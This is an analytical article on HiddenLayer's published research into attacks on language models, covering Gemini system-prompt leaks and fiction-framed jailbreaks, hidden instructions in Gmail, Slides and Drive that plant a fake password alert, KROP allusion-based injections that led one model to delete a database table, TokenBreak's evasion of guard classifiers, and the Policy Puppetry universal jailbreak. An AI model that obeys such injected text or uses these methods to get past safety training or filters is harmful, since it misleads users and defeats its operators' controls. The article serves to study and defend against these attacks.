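# Kenneth Yeung's research at HiddenLayer on language-model jailbreaks and prompt injection

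## The Google Gemini reports of 2024 and Google's response

Kenneth Yeung is a security researcher who studies how people can get large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to break rules set by their makers and operators. He works at HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI. He was an associate threat researcher there in March 2024, and the company's research team page, *Advancing the Science of AI Security*, has since listed him as Senior AI Security Researcher. When OWASP, a software-security foundation, introduced him as a conference speaker in 2025, it described him as a top finisher in two contests, HackAPrompt 2023 and Dreadnode's Man vs Machine. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff et al., 2023) reports that entrants in HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition in tricking language models, sent more than 600,000 prompts against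 three models.

In 2024 HiddenLayer published two reports on Gemini. The first, from March, has no named authors, though Yeung explained it to the press. He wrote the second, from September, with his colleague Jason Martin.

### Basic terms

A developer who builds a chatbot on someone else's language model first gives the model written instructions, called the *system prompt*. These might include a passphrase and tell the model to be helpful but keep the passphrase secret. When a user asks for the passphrase, the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's request as one run of text, and only its training makes it tend to give the developer's instructions more weight.

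A user's wording that gets the model to reveal the passphrase is a *prompt injection*, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker places the text in material that the model reads, such as an email or a shared document. The victim is an ordinary user who has typed nothing unusual.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its *safety training* should make it refuse. Companies use this training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A passphrase is not harmful content, so getting a chatbot to reveal one is not a jailbreak in this sense. Usage varies, however. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt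 Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, counts jailbreaks as one type of direct prompt injection.

Security researchers call a jailbreak *universal* if it can draw any kind of harmful content from a given model, and *transferable* if it works on many different models. The *attack success rate* is the share of either attempts or test items on which an attack works. The difference matters because an attacker who can try fifty times needs only one success.

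Two defences come up repeatedly. One is to train the model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above other text the model reads. The other is a *guard model*, a separate classifier that screens text before it reaches the model or the user. In the passphrase example, a model trained on the hierarchy should keep the secret however the user asks, and a guard model might catch the passphrase in the output.

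### The tests of March 2024

Google sold Gemini in three sizes, called Nano, Pro and Ultra. For *New Google Gemini Vulnerability Enabling Profound Misuse* (2024), HiddenLayer's testers ran Pro mainly in MakerSuite, Google's tool for developers building on the model. They wrote a system prompt that contained a secret passphrase and an instruction not to reveal it, and they left the output randomness settings at their defaults. They could reach Ultra only through Gemini Advanced, the paid consumer product, where Google controlled the system prompt.

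Gemini Pro refused a direct request for its system prompt and denied having one. It revealed the secret passphrase in the prompt when the request was reworded. A long string of meaningless text also led it to restate its instructions, including the passphrase.

The planted passphrase is the best feature of this test because it let HiddenLayer compare the output with a known original. The original was three short sentences, but the reworded request returned a list of twelve rules. One contained the real passphrase. The other eleven, on subjects such as friendliness, privacy and obeying the law, matched nothing that HiddenLayer had put in. The model most likely made them up, producing rules an assistant might plausibly have. Google could have placed its own instructions ahead of the developer's, but HiddenLayer offered no evidence of that and did not comment on the mismatch.

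The leak was real, but most of the leaked text was probably invented. Press coverage missed this. Dark Reading's *Google's Gemini AI Vulnerable to Content Manipulation* described the extra text as "a list of other system prompts", and SC Media's *Google Gemini bugs enable prompt leaks, injection via Workspace plugin* called it a list of other hidden instructions.

The mismatch matters most for Ultra. HiddenLayer wrote that it could not test the leaks on Ultra because it did not control the system prompt, but a few lines later it reported extracting segments of Ultra's system prompt with a slightly different request. It had no original to compare them with. If eleven out of twelve rules were spurious in the one case that anyone could check, the Ultra text might be genuine, partly genuine or wholly made up. Getting the same wording in several new conversations would have been some evidence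 that the text was genuine, but HiddenLayer did not report such a check.

A second group of tests used jailbreaks, in the ordinary sense, to get around Gemini's safety training. Google had taken particular care to stop Gemini from generating false claims about elections. Pro refused to write an article about a 2024 US presidential election between a caveman and a cartoon character, but wrote it once the testers presented the request as fiction. The same approach worked on Ultra, which also gave instructions for hotwiring a car after a longer conversation built up in stages. The election article is weak evidence of danger because no voter would have believed it, but it shows that the model's refusal depended on how the request was framed.

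The third failure was an indirect prompt injection. An extension let Gemini Advanced read a user's Google documents. Google had offered a similar feature in the early days of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, but according to HiddenLayer withdrew it because of the risk from malicious files. The testers put instructions in a document and then asked Gemini what the document contained. Gemini's reply was a request for a document password. When the tester entered one, Gemini returned a short, boastful poem about having stolen the password.

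Nothing had been stolen. HiddenLayer suggested that a real attacker could send the password to himself, but did not demonstrate that step. SC Media noted that answers drawing on the extension came with a list of the items considered, which gave an alert user a clue. HiddenLayer replied that an attacker could give the file an innocent name, and that the email version of the extension showed no such list.

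### "Inverse scaling"

HiddenLayer attributed the first leak to what it called the "Inverse Scaling property" of language models. It argued that as models grow, fine-tuning them on every existing example of an attack becomes extremely difficult, so they remain vulnerable to rewordings that the developers did not train them on.

"Inverse scaling" usually has a narrower meaning. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, define it as worse performance on a task as parameters, training data or training computation increase. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) use the term in the same way. To show inverse scaling, a researcher has to give the same task to models of different sizes and find that the larger ones do worse. HiddenLayer tested Pro and Ultra through different products, with different control over the system prompt,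 and reported no counts. Its argument is that no training set can hold every way to phrase a request, which is also true for small models.

The underlying suspicion has better support than the terminology. In one of the eleven tasks that McKenzie and colleagues studied, which tests prompt injection, the model must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. The last sentence contains a command. Very small models could not do the task. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training, then worsened in every model family tested. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models had become good enough at following instructions to follow the injected ones. Because the score measures how much probability the model gives to the correct continuation, not whether its answer is right, part of the decline could also be growing confidence in wrong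 continuations.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that the trend reversed on six of the collection's eleven tasks once models were large enough. Shi and colleagues observed that Gemini's general ability had improved greatly since early 2024 without a similar improvement in its resistance to indirect injection, and that models better at following instructions were occasionally easier to attack. These findings are closer to HiddenLayer's view that the staged conversation had exploited Ultra's reasoning ability. But HiddenLayer did not report trying the same conversation with Pro, and its claim needs that comparison.

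### The first replies

HiddenLayer disclosed its findings to Google DeepMind. Google told SC Media that it had no evidence of anyone using the weaknesses to harm Gemini's users, and that such weaknesses are not uncommon across the industry. It cited the spam filters in Gmail and Drive and its cleaning of user input as protection against injected text. A spokesperson said that the election article was fictional and that Google was about to restrict Gemini's answers on elections anyway. Google also told both outlets that it regularly runs exercises in which it attacks its own models, and that it trains them against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

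Yeung agreed that the vulnerabilities were not unique to Gemini. He told Dark Reading that they were present in most language models, with varying degrees of impact. "These risks can be mitigated with proper awareness and security measures," he said. But he suggested that an attacker who obtained a medical support bot's system prompt could learn which database commands the bot had access to and use them to extract information. That risk depends on what a developer has connected to the model, and the Gemini tests did not include such a setup. SC Media reported that HiddenLayer advised developers to keep sensitive data out of system prompts.

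### Gmail, Slides and Drive

By September 2024 Google was rolling out Gemini for Workspace, which puts the assistant in a side panel next to a user's email, slides and files. In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024) tested whether text from an outsider could control what appeared in that panel.

They began with Gmail, sending themselves an email containing instructions to the assistant and then asking the panel about it. In a harmless first version, the assistant addressed the user by a silly name and recited a poem. In the second, instructions that a human reader would not see made the panel display an alert that the user's password had been compromised, with a link to a false address for changing it. This is ordinary phishing, except that the warning comes from Google's own assistant, which a user has more reason to trust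 than a stranger's email.

The researchers hid instructions in a Google Slides presentation, and the assistant replaced its summary with verses based on the lyrics of a 1980s pop song. Slides produced a summary as soon as someone opened the file, so a victim would not have had to ask for one.

Martin and Yeung tested Drive after noticing by accident that the instructions from their slides "occasionally" appeared in the Drive panel as well. Drive's assistant seemed to use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant ones and passes them to the model along with the question. A planted file could therefore affect an answer about another file. They put a rant about bananas and a document with instructions in the same account, asked for a summary of the rant, and got the output specified in the instructions.

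The researchers then shared the document containing the instructions from one account to another. The first attempt did not quite work. The assistant correctly reported that the second account held nothing about bananas, although it also suggested summarising the planted file. The injection succeeded after the researchers added a banana document and renamed the planted file to match the topic. The Drive test used a tactic that a HiddenLayer spokesperson had described to SC Media in March, when they said that an attacker who knew what a victim was working on could name a file to match.

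These tests show that an outsider could decide what the assistant displayed in three products, but not how often such attacks would work. Martin and Yeung gave no attack success rate and did not say how many attempts failed, though their use of "occasionally" suggests that at least one effect was irregular. They used test accounts and had no real victims. The assistant sent no private data anywhere, and nobody measured whether people would believe the false alert. Because they emailed the Gmail message to themselves, the test also gives little evidence of whether Google's spam filters, which Google had named as a protection in March, would have stopped the same message from a stranger.

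### "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)"

Martin and Yeung reported the injections to Google. By their account, Google decided not to track the Gmail finding as a security issue and closed the ticket as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Google told them it already knew about the Slides issue and also classed it as intended behaviour. SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Shows How Threat Actors Could Abuse Google's Gemini AI Assistant* reported that Google planned no fixes.

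Google's rules gave the decision some support. Under the criteria for AI bug reports that Google (2023) had published the previous October, a prompt injection qualified if it was invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account or assets. The September injections were invisible, but they changed only what the panel displayed. Google also gave no reward for issues it already knew about, such as the one in Slides. More broadly, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a feature. The second category could apply to email summaries, because the assistant has to read whatever strangers send.

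But the 2023 criteria also admitted injections into tools whose output feeds "decisions that directly affect victim users". The false alert in the Gmail demonstration qualifies if these include a person's decision to type a password into a web page because Google's assistant told them to, but not if the clause covers only decisions by software. The exclusion for jailbreaks does not cover the demonstration, because it applied to people producing bad content in their own session, whereas an indirect injection targets someone else.

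The label was also a poor one, since Google intended its assistant to summarise email but can hardly have intended it to pass on a stranger's false password alert. A report that earns no reward can still show that a product needs more protection, and under the abuse rules, features open to abuse need protections against exploitation at scale. "Won't Fix" may have been a fair decision on the reward, but it did not last as Google's position on protection.

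### Google's later position

In May 2025 Shi and colleagues described how Google DeepMind had been testing Gemini against indirect injection. They cited Martin and Yeung's report and work by two other outside researchers as evidence that the threat was realistic, and wrote that their test set-up mirrored these public attacks and early internal testing. Their simulated attacker went further than Martin and Yeung had by trying to make the model send out private data. They attributed the vulnerability to current models' inability to perfectly distinguish instructions they should trust from data they should not. Training on examples of attacks made Gemini harder to attack, but Shi and colleagues did not expect training alone to solve the problem and argued for defences at every layer of the system.

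The following month Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) set out those layers for Workspace and the Gemini app:

- classifiers, then still rolling out, that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out
- reminders placed around the content, telling the model to keep to the user's task
- removal of suspicious links from answers, and a block on loading external images
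- a request for the user's confirmation before risky actions, such as deleting calendar events
- a notice to the user when a defence has stopped something

The removal of links is directly relevant to the Gmail demonstration, whose purpose was to put a false link in the panel. In March 2024 HiddenLayer had also recommended that Google scan files for injections, which is roughly what the classifiers do. This does not establish that HiddenLayer caused either change. Google thanked three outside researchers by name, none from HiddenLayer, and scanning for hostile input is an obvious idea.

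Google changed its reward rules less than it changed the product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme pays most for attacks that alter a victim's account or data and also covers leaks of sensitive information. It excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections that affect only content, because Google does not consider a reward programme the right way to handle them, so a false alert in a side panel would probably still earn no reward.

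By April 2026, Google no longer described indirect prompt injection as a problem with an end. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that it "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" and described a repeating process for defending against it. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, the reward programme and public disclosures. Staff reproduce and catalogue each attack, generate variants of it, and retrain the defences on those variants. They then run simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with a given defence switched on and off. A published report like Martin and Yeung's would now enter the catalogue whether or not it qualified for a reward.

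A later case went very differently from theirs. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that the security firm SafeBreach had found that hostile text in phone notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Slack, could take over Gemini. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* that SafeBreach told Google in August 2025 and that Google mitigated the flaw by mid-November with better content classifiers. The attack could operate devices in the victim's home and change numbers in their contacts. It therefore altered the victim's assets, which the 2023 criteria had asked for and the September 2024 demonstrations had not done.

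## Two papers on the limits of prompt filters: KROP (2024) and TokenBreak (2025)

Google's later defences for Gemini include classifiers that search emails and files for malicious instructions. Two papers by Yeung and his HiddenLayer colleagues concern how well such screening can work. KROP (2024) describes attacks whose text contains no recognisable instruction. TokenBreak (2025) measures the effect of slightly altering the words that would give an attack away.

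### KROP: the argument

In *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)*, Martin and Yeung (2024) described a form of prompt injection three months before their report on Gemini for Workspace. The prompt conveys an instruction by referring to things the model already knows instead of stating it. A filter that looks for forbidden words finds none in the prompt, because the model supplies them from its training.

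The name KROP comes from return-oriented programming, a way of attacking ordinary software. Many computers won't run code that arrives as data, so an attacker gains little by sending a malicious program. The attacker instead finds short fragments of machine code already in the target's memory, each ending in a "return" instruction, and makes them run one after another. Each fragment is a legitimate part of the software, but running them in that sequence causes the harm. KROP replaces the fragments with facts and cultural references from the model's training data.

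The analogy with return-oriented programming explains why keeping out hostile material does not help when the target already contains the parts needed for an attack. It is weaker on reliability, because a fragment of machine code does the same thing every time it runs, while a model can miss an allusion or complete it differently. Martin and Yeung reported no repeated trials, which would be needed to show how often a KROP attack works.

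### KROP: the evidence

The researchers reported individual successes. In one, ChatGPT refused to have DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, draw Mickey Mouse smoking, but produced the picture once the researchers replaced both the character and the act with allusions. This was a jailbreak because it got past OpenAI's content policy, though a smoking cartoon mouse is a mild example of what such a policy should stop.

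Another demonstration used a sample application from LangChain, a popular framework for building software on language models. The application turns a user's question into a command in SQL, the standard database language, and runs it. Without any added protection, it deleted a table of employees when the researchers told it to. They then added a line to the system prompt forbidding that command, and the model refused the same request. When they made the request indirectly, the model still produced the command, and the application deleted the table.

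The deletion was a concrete loss, and none of the Gemini demonstrations had caused one. But the application's only defence was one line in its system prompt, so the test is evidence against relying on written prohibitions, not against filters. The model's output was an ordinary SQL command, so a simple check between the model and the database could have stopped it, however the attacker had worded the input.

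In the abstract, Martin and Yeung nevertheless called such attacks "virtually undetectable" to most prompt filters and safety training. The paper's last demonstration comes closest to testing this claim. They disguised a harmless injection of a well-known type and got the model to follow it. They wrote that conventional filters would flag the plain version but could not distinguish the disguised one from innocent text, though they named no filter and reported no test against one. They also acknowledged that the method resembled WordGame, an obfuscation technique that other researchers had published a few weeks earlier.

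The claim that the attack is "virtually undetectable" is an untested hypothesis. It is plausible for a filter that matches keywords, but much less obvious for a guard model that is itself a large language model. A guard with the same general knowledge as its target might follow the same allusions, and might also notice that a request is oddly roundabout.

*Boosting Security for AI*, HiddenLayer's post about the paper, made the stronger claim that existing defences "cannot effectively stop attacks" of this kind. HiddenLayer recommended four measures that it said greatly reduce the risk: careful system prompts, fine-tuning to keep the model on task, giving the model no more access than it needs, and having it fill in values for a fixed database command instead of writing the command. The last two are the stronger advice because they work even when nobody recognises the attack. With a fixed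 command, the model in the LangChain demonstration could not have deleted the table.

### How tokenizers affect a guard model

*TokenBreak* (2025), by Kasimir Schulz, Yeung and Kieran Evans, includes measurements and reports that small changes to a text can mislead a guard model while a language model or a person still understands the text.

This happens because of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the units a model processes. Common words usually have their own token, but the tokenizer breaks longer or rarer words into several pieces. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) gives the word "tokenization" as an example. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small classifier that has learned to associate one token with attacks can miss the word when it is split into unfamiliar pieces. A large language model, trained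 on far more text, can often still work out the meaning.

Three methods of tokenizing are common:

- **Byte-pair encoding (BPE)** builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the symbols that most often occur side by side, then applies the same merges to new text.
- **WordPiece** also merges symbols, but chooses the merges that most improve a statistical model of the training text. It splits a new word by taking the longest piece it knows, starting from the beginning.
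- **Unigram** begins with a large vocabulary and discards the least useful entries. It splits new text in whichever way is most probable overall.

Small alterations could make BPE and WordPiece split a telltale word in the wrong places, while Unigram tended to keep it whole. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) reported in *The TokenBreak Attack*, HiddenLayer's post on the work, that they could predict from a guard model's family whether the attack would work, since each family has its own tokenizer. BERT and DistilBERT models, which use WordPiece, and RoBERTa models, which use BPE, were vulnerable. Versions 2 and 3 of DeBERTa, which use Unigram, were not. They therefore advised choosing guard models with Unigram tokenizers.

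### What the nine models caught

The researchers tested nine guard models on three tasks: detecting prompt injection, toxic language and spam. For each task they used one model with each type of tokenizer, and they gave every model 1,000 samples. The evasion rate is the share of originally caught samples that the model missed after they were altered.

| Tokenizer | Prompt injection: caught before | Prompt injection: evasion rate | Prompt injection: caught after | Toxicity: caught after |
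|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 62.2% | 2.09% | 60.9% | 58.6% |
| WordPiece | 58.8% | 11.90% | 51.8% | 18.8% |
| Unigram | 35.6% | 0% | 35.6% | 87.7% |

On prompt injection, the BPE model flagged 622 of its 1,000 samples. Alteration got 13 of those flagged prompts past the model, leaving 609. The WordPiece model flagged 588 and missed 70 of those after alteration, leaving 518. The Unigram model missed none after alteration, but it had flagged only 356 to begin with, so it still caught the fewest. The attack would have needed an evasion rate of about 43% to bring the BPE model down to 356, some twenty times what it achieved, and about 39% to do the same to the WordPiece model.

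Following the advice to choose Unigram would have meant picking the model with the lowest detection rate for prompt injection. The same advice would have worked well for toxicity, where the Unigram model still caught 87.7% of the samples after the attack, while the WordPiece model missed more than four out of five.

The results differ because a tokenizer is only one feature of a guard model. Each combination of task and tokenizer had only one model, and the models also differed in training. The evasion rates compare each model with itself, so they are reasonable evidence that the tokenizer matters for this attack. The overall detection rates compare different products, so the tokenizer may explain little of the gaps between them. A buyer would do better to test candidate models on altered and unaltered text than to choose by tokenizer.

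### Were the prompts attacks?

Another problem is that the prompt-injection samples came from Mosscap, a collection of messages from a contest in which players tried to get a chatbot to reveal a password. A month before the TokenBreak post, HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) had listed Mosscap under "Not Recommended". It described the collection as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and benign prompts that was repetitive, had a narrow objective, and was generally unsuitable for benchmarking.

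By contrast, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, counts all of its roughly 10,000 Mosscap prompts as malicious. That is defensible if every message in a password-stealing contest counts as part of an attack, but less so if a player opened with a greeting or an ordinary question, which a good guard model should let through.

If HiddenLayer's description is right, the percentages for prompt injection are not true detection rates. If half of the 1,000 samples were harmless, for example, the BPE model's 622 flags would include at least 122 false alarms, and the Unigram model's 356 could cover up to 71% of the real attacks. If every sample was an attack, the Unigram model missed nearly two thirds of them. The paper gives no false-positive rates, which would have helped show which case is closer to the truth. Some of the 13 and 70 prompts that got through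 may also have been harmless prompts that the guard model had wrongly flagged at first.

### Did the altered text still work?

An altered prompt that fools the guard model is useless to an attacker if the target model cannot understand it. The researchers tested whether the target could still understand altered prompts by trying three on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model with about 600 million parameters, behind a guard model that used BPE. The guard caught all three originals and none of the altered versions, and the language model treated both versions the same way.

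The test showed understanding but not a successful injection, and Evans and colleagues wrote that it "did not result in an undesirable output or actions". They said their research began with an altered prompt that got past a guard model and still worked on its target, but they gave no details about the target or how often the prompt worked.

Using such a small model is not a weakness in itself, because if it can read the altered text, larger models probably can too. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, also expected guard models to be used mostly with smaller models that companies run themselves, since the largest models are better at resisting attacks on their own. The evidence still lacks a case in which the target model carried out a harmful instruction that the guard would otherwise have stopped.

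### Unigram under other attacks

Chester, a researcher at the security firm SpecterOps, published his work nine days before HiddenLayer's post. He found that Prompt Guard 2, a Meta classifier that uses a Unigram tokenizer, could be made to label an injection as safe if the wording was chosen with that tokenizer in mind. In one example, a Qwen model understood the text and followed it. Chester acknowledged that he could not give a formula that would always produce text that target models accept and understand, and that he had not studied how well those models resist injection.

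His attack was not TokenBreak, so it does not contradict the finding that Unigram models resisted TokenBreak. But it does undermine the broader advice, because switching to Unigram removes one weakness, and an attacker who knows about the switch can look for another.

Later measurements of tokenizers also show no general advantage for Unigram. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, changed characters in a different way from TokenBreak and measured the effect on token counts. The count rose 3.40-fold for BERT, 4.00-fold for RoBERTa and 4.12-fold for DeBERTa, the family that HiddenLayer had found immune to TokenBreak. The study attributes the weakness to any splitting of words into pieces. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared edits to characters with edits to whole words across five tokenizers. Character edits disturbed the token sequence 6.2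 to 9.8 times as much as word edits, and the ratio was highest for a tokenizer built with SentencePiece, a toolkit often used for Unigram. Neither study tested whether a guard model would miss an attack, but their results make it unlikely that Unigram protects against altered characters in general.

### The proposed defence and the alternative of training

*TokenBreak* also proposes a defensive layer that can be added without retraining the guard model. The layer reduced the mean evasion rate, the share of originally caught texts that got past a model, from 33.09% to 12.63%. Without it, both evasion rates for prompt injection were already well below 33.09%, so most of the evasion was in toxicity and spam.

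The result is encouraging but incomplete. *TokenBreak* does not report the false-positive rate with the defence on or the detection rate on unaltered attacks. A layer that simply made a guard model flag more text would also reduce evasion, but it would wrongly flag more text from legitimate users.

Developers can also train guard models on altered text, and Shire and Kim (2026) provide evidence for this approach in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained two detectors on a collection that included attacks with altered characters, then tested them on 405 held-out attacks with the same kinds of alteration. The DistilBERT detector caught 98.8% and the DeBERTa detector 98.7%, so DistilBERT's WordPiece tokenizer did not put it at a disadvantage. Prompt Guard 2, used as released, caught only 32%, but it also caught just 37% of the attacks in the main test set, so the alterations account for only a small part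 of its low detection rate.

These results cover alterations that the detectors were trained on, so they do not show how well the detectors would handle TokenBreak or a new method. The trained detectors' sensitivity also caused false alarms. DeBERTa blocked 31% of a set of harmless prompts from public collections, and DistilBERT blocked 46%. Shire and Kim chose prompts on subjects such as security and system prompts to provoke mistakes, so everyday rates would be lower, but the figures show why tests of a defence should count false alarms.

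Other work suggests that a vulnerable tokenizer does not make every alteration effective. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), mild changes to spam barely moved the scores of a DistilBERT classifier, which belongs to a family that Evans and colleagues had described as always susceptible. These changes differed from TokenBreak's, so the result is not a failed replication. *Evasion Attacks* also shows only a few cases and warns against concluding that such classifiers are robust. *PIDS-Bench*, likewise, does not show that a defence against TokenBreak works.

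In his own post in May 2026, Yeung wrote that text altered in this way would be "almost impossible to flag" for classifiers that had not seen such changes in training, which he thought was often the case. The original figures for prompt injection do not support the "almost impossible" claim. After alteration, the BPE model still flagged about 98% of the prompts it had caught before, and the WordPiece model about 88%. The WordPiece model's 18.8% on toxicity is closer to his description.

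Yeung's practical advice had improved, however. He no longer recommended Unigram, and he advised organisations to inspect both the raw text and the tokens, convert unusual characters to standard forms, check the format of any commands a model sends to other software, and keep testing against new attacks.

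## The 2025 Policy Puppetry report and its claim about safety training

On 24 April 2025, between the KROP and TokenBreak papers, HiddenLayer published *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, by Conor McCauley, Yeung, Jason Martin and Kasimir Schulz. The report describes Policy Puppetry, a technique that leads a model to treat a user's text as if it were policy governing the model's behaviour. It concerns the safety training inside the model, while KROP and TokenBreak concern the filters around it.

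The four concluded that leading models share a flaw in their training and cannot police themselves, a much broader conclusion than Yeung and his colleagues had drawn from the Gemini tests. In March 2024, Yeung had told Dark Reading that awareness and security measures could mitigate such risks. But the 2025 report was a joint company publication, so its harsher tone does not show that his view had changed.

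### The tests

The researchers built a healthcare chatbot whose system prompt required a fixed refusal to any request for medical advice. They used a prompt injection written for that chatbot to get it to provide a treatment plan for skin cancer. They then generalized the prompt into a jailbreak and reported results for 21 models from eight providers.

| Provider | Effective | Effective "with minor adjustments" |
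|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 Preview, GPT-4.1 | o1, o3-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
| Microsoft | Copilot | |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5 72B | |
| Mistral AI | Mixtral 8x22B | |

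The three models that needed adjustments are all reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. McCauley and colleagues thought such models "slightly more resilient". But DeepSeek R1 is also a reasoning model and needed no adjustment, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI and Google may have trained their models more thoroughly to refuse.

The researchers called the technique universal and transferable, meaning an attacker could change the subject or the target without devising a new attack. They also said it was the first bypass to work on almost all frontier models since developers introduced instruction-hierarchy training. Policy Puppetry gave a user's text the authority that this training reserves for the developer.

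Others had come close to the same result. The day after HiddenLayer's report, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks from outside researchers. One worked on services from eight companies and the other on seven, with almost identical wording on each. The centre, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, had begun notifying companies on 6 March. CPO Magazine's *HiddenLayer Prompt Injection Attack Able to Break the Guardrails* also described a technique that Microsoft's security team had published in March and tested successfully on a broad range of leading models. These methods relied on several turns of conversation, so HiddenLayer's claim to be first is strongest for a single reusable prompt.

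### "All" and "almost all"

The report's title refers to "All Major LLMs", but its conclusion refers to "almost all frontier AI models". Two versions of the attack partly explain the difference. A template worked on every model in the table if the researchers changed one section, and a fixed prompt worked on almost all of them. But the researchers also wrote that attackers would no longer "have to adjust attacks for each specific model", although they had made separate adjustments for o1 and Gemini 2.5. The table also omits Grok, xAI's chatbot, which both jailbreaks in the CERT note affected.

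A modified version of the technique drew what looked like system prompts from many leading models, but not from the more advanced reasoning models. The researchers showed examples from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. As with Gemini Ultra in 2024, they had no original prompts to compare with the output. One user in *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, tried the extraction on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got slightly different text each time. One version gave the date as January 2024, more than a year before Anthropic released that model. The text was probably invented, at least in part.

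### What the table leaves out

McCauley and colleagues did not report how many times they tried each model, how often the technique worked, or which harmful subjects they tried on which model. They also gave no rule for deciding whether a reply counted as a success. They published example outputs from seven models, which show that the technique could work. They wrote that a further change gave "more consistent results" on the worst requests and the more advanced models, so some attempts presumably failed.

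HiddenLayer's table would presumably mark a prompt "Yes" whether it works once in ten tries or every time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured this difference in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They collected ten replies to every jailbreak prompt and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They called the average score the jailbreak's strength and used the highest score to judge success. A prompt that produces one fully harmful reply and nine refusals has a top score of 1 but an average of 0.1.

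Showing that a jailbreak is universal also requires testing many different requests on the same model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. HiddenLayer's table doesn't show whether Policy Puppetry would have met that standard on any of the 21 models.

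The researchers also did not report checking whether the harmful answers were correct. A fluent set of instructions for making a weapon may be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this problem without handling dangerous material. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbroke them, and compared the answers with those of the original model. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, so a fall from 80% correct to 40% is a tax of 50%. The tax ranged from very little to 92% across eight techniques, which did not include Policy Puppetry.

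Two of the models they used, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, are also in HiddenLayer's table, so a large loss of accuracy is possible there. It may be less likely in newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), by Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, found that this loss has almost disappeared in recent frontier models, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave.

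### From one technique to a shared flaw

HiddenLayer built a long argument on these results, partly in the report and partly in a companion post five days later, Kristin Sestito's *Universal Bypass Discovery* (2025). It has five steps:

1. One technique works on models from many companies.
2. The flaw must therefore lie in the way those companies train their models.
3. A flaw in the training is hard to patch.
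4. Models therefore cannot monitor themselves for dangerous content.
5. Organisations therefore need additional security tools.

The evidence for the opening step is good if that step means only that the technique worked at least once on each model. HiddenLayer published its prompts so others could try them, and users in the Hacker News discussion reported mixed results. One said the technique failed on DeepSeek's hosted models and on several models running on his own computer. He suspected the companies had already patched it, but they could not have patched the copies on his computer. Another user got DeepSeek V3 to produce a supposed system prompt. These reports are anecdotes, and few users gave enough detail for anyone to repeat their tests.

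Success on eight providers' models needs a common explanation. CERT likewise thought its two jailbreaks indicated "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". But HiddenLayer was inconsistent about where the weakness lies. The report criticises relying solely on RLHF, but also refers to how models learn from text about instructions and policies. Martin told TechSpective that the vulnerability was "rooted deep in the model's training data" (*One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards*, 2025). If Martin is right, the problem starts before safety training, which then fails to remove it.

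Other research supports the idea of a shared weakness but points to a different cause. Princeton's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* describes work on "shallow safety alignment", the finding that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's reply. A single weakness of that kind lets several different attacks through, and it would be a fault in safety training itself.

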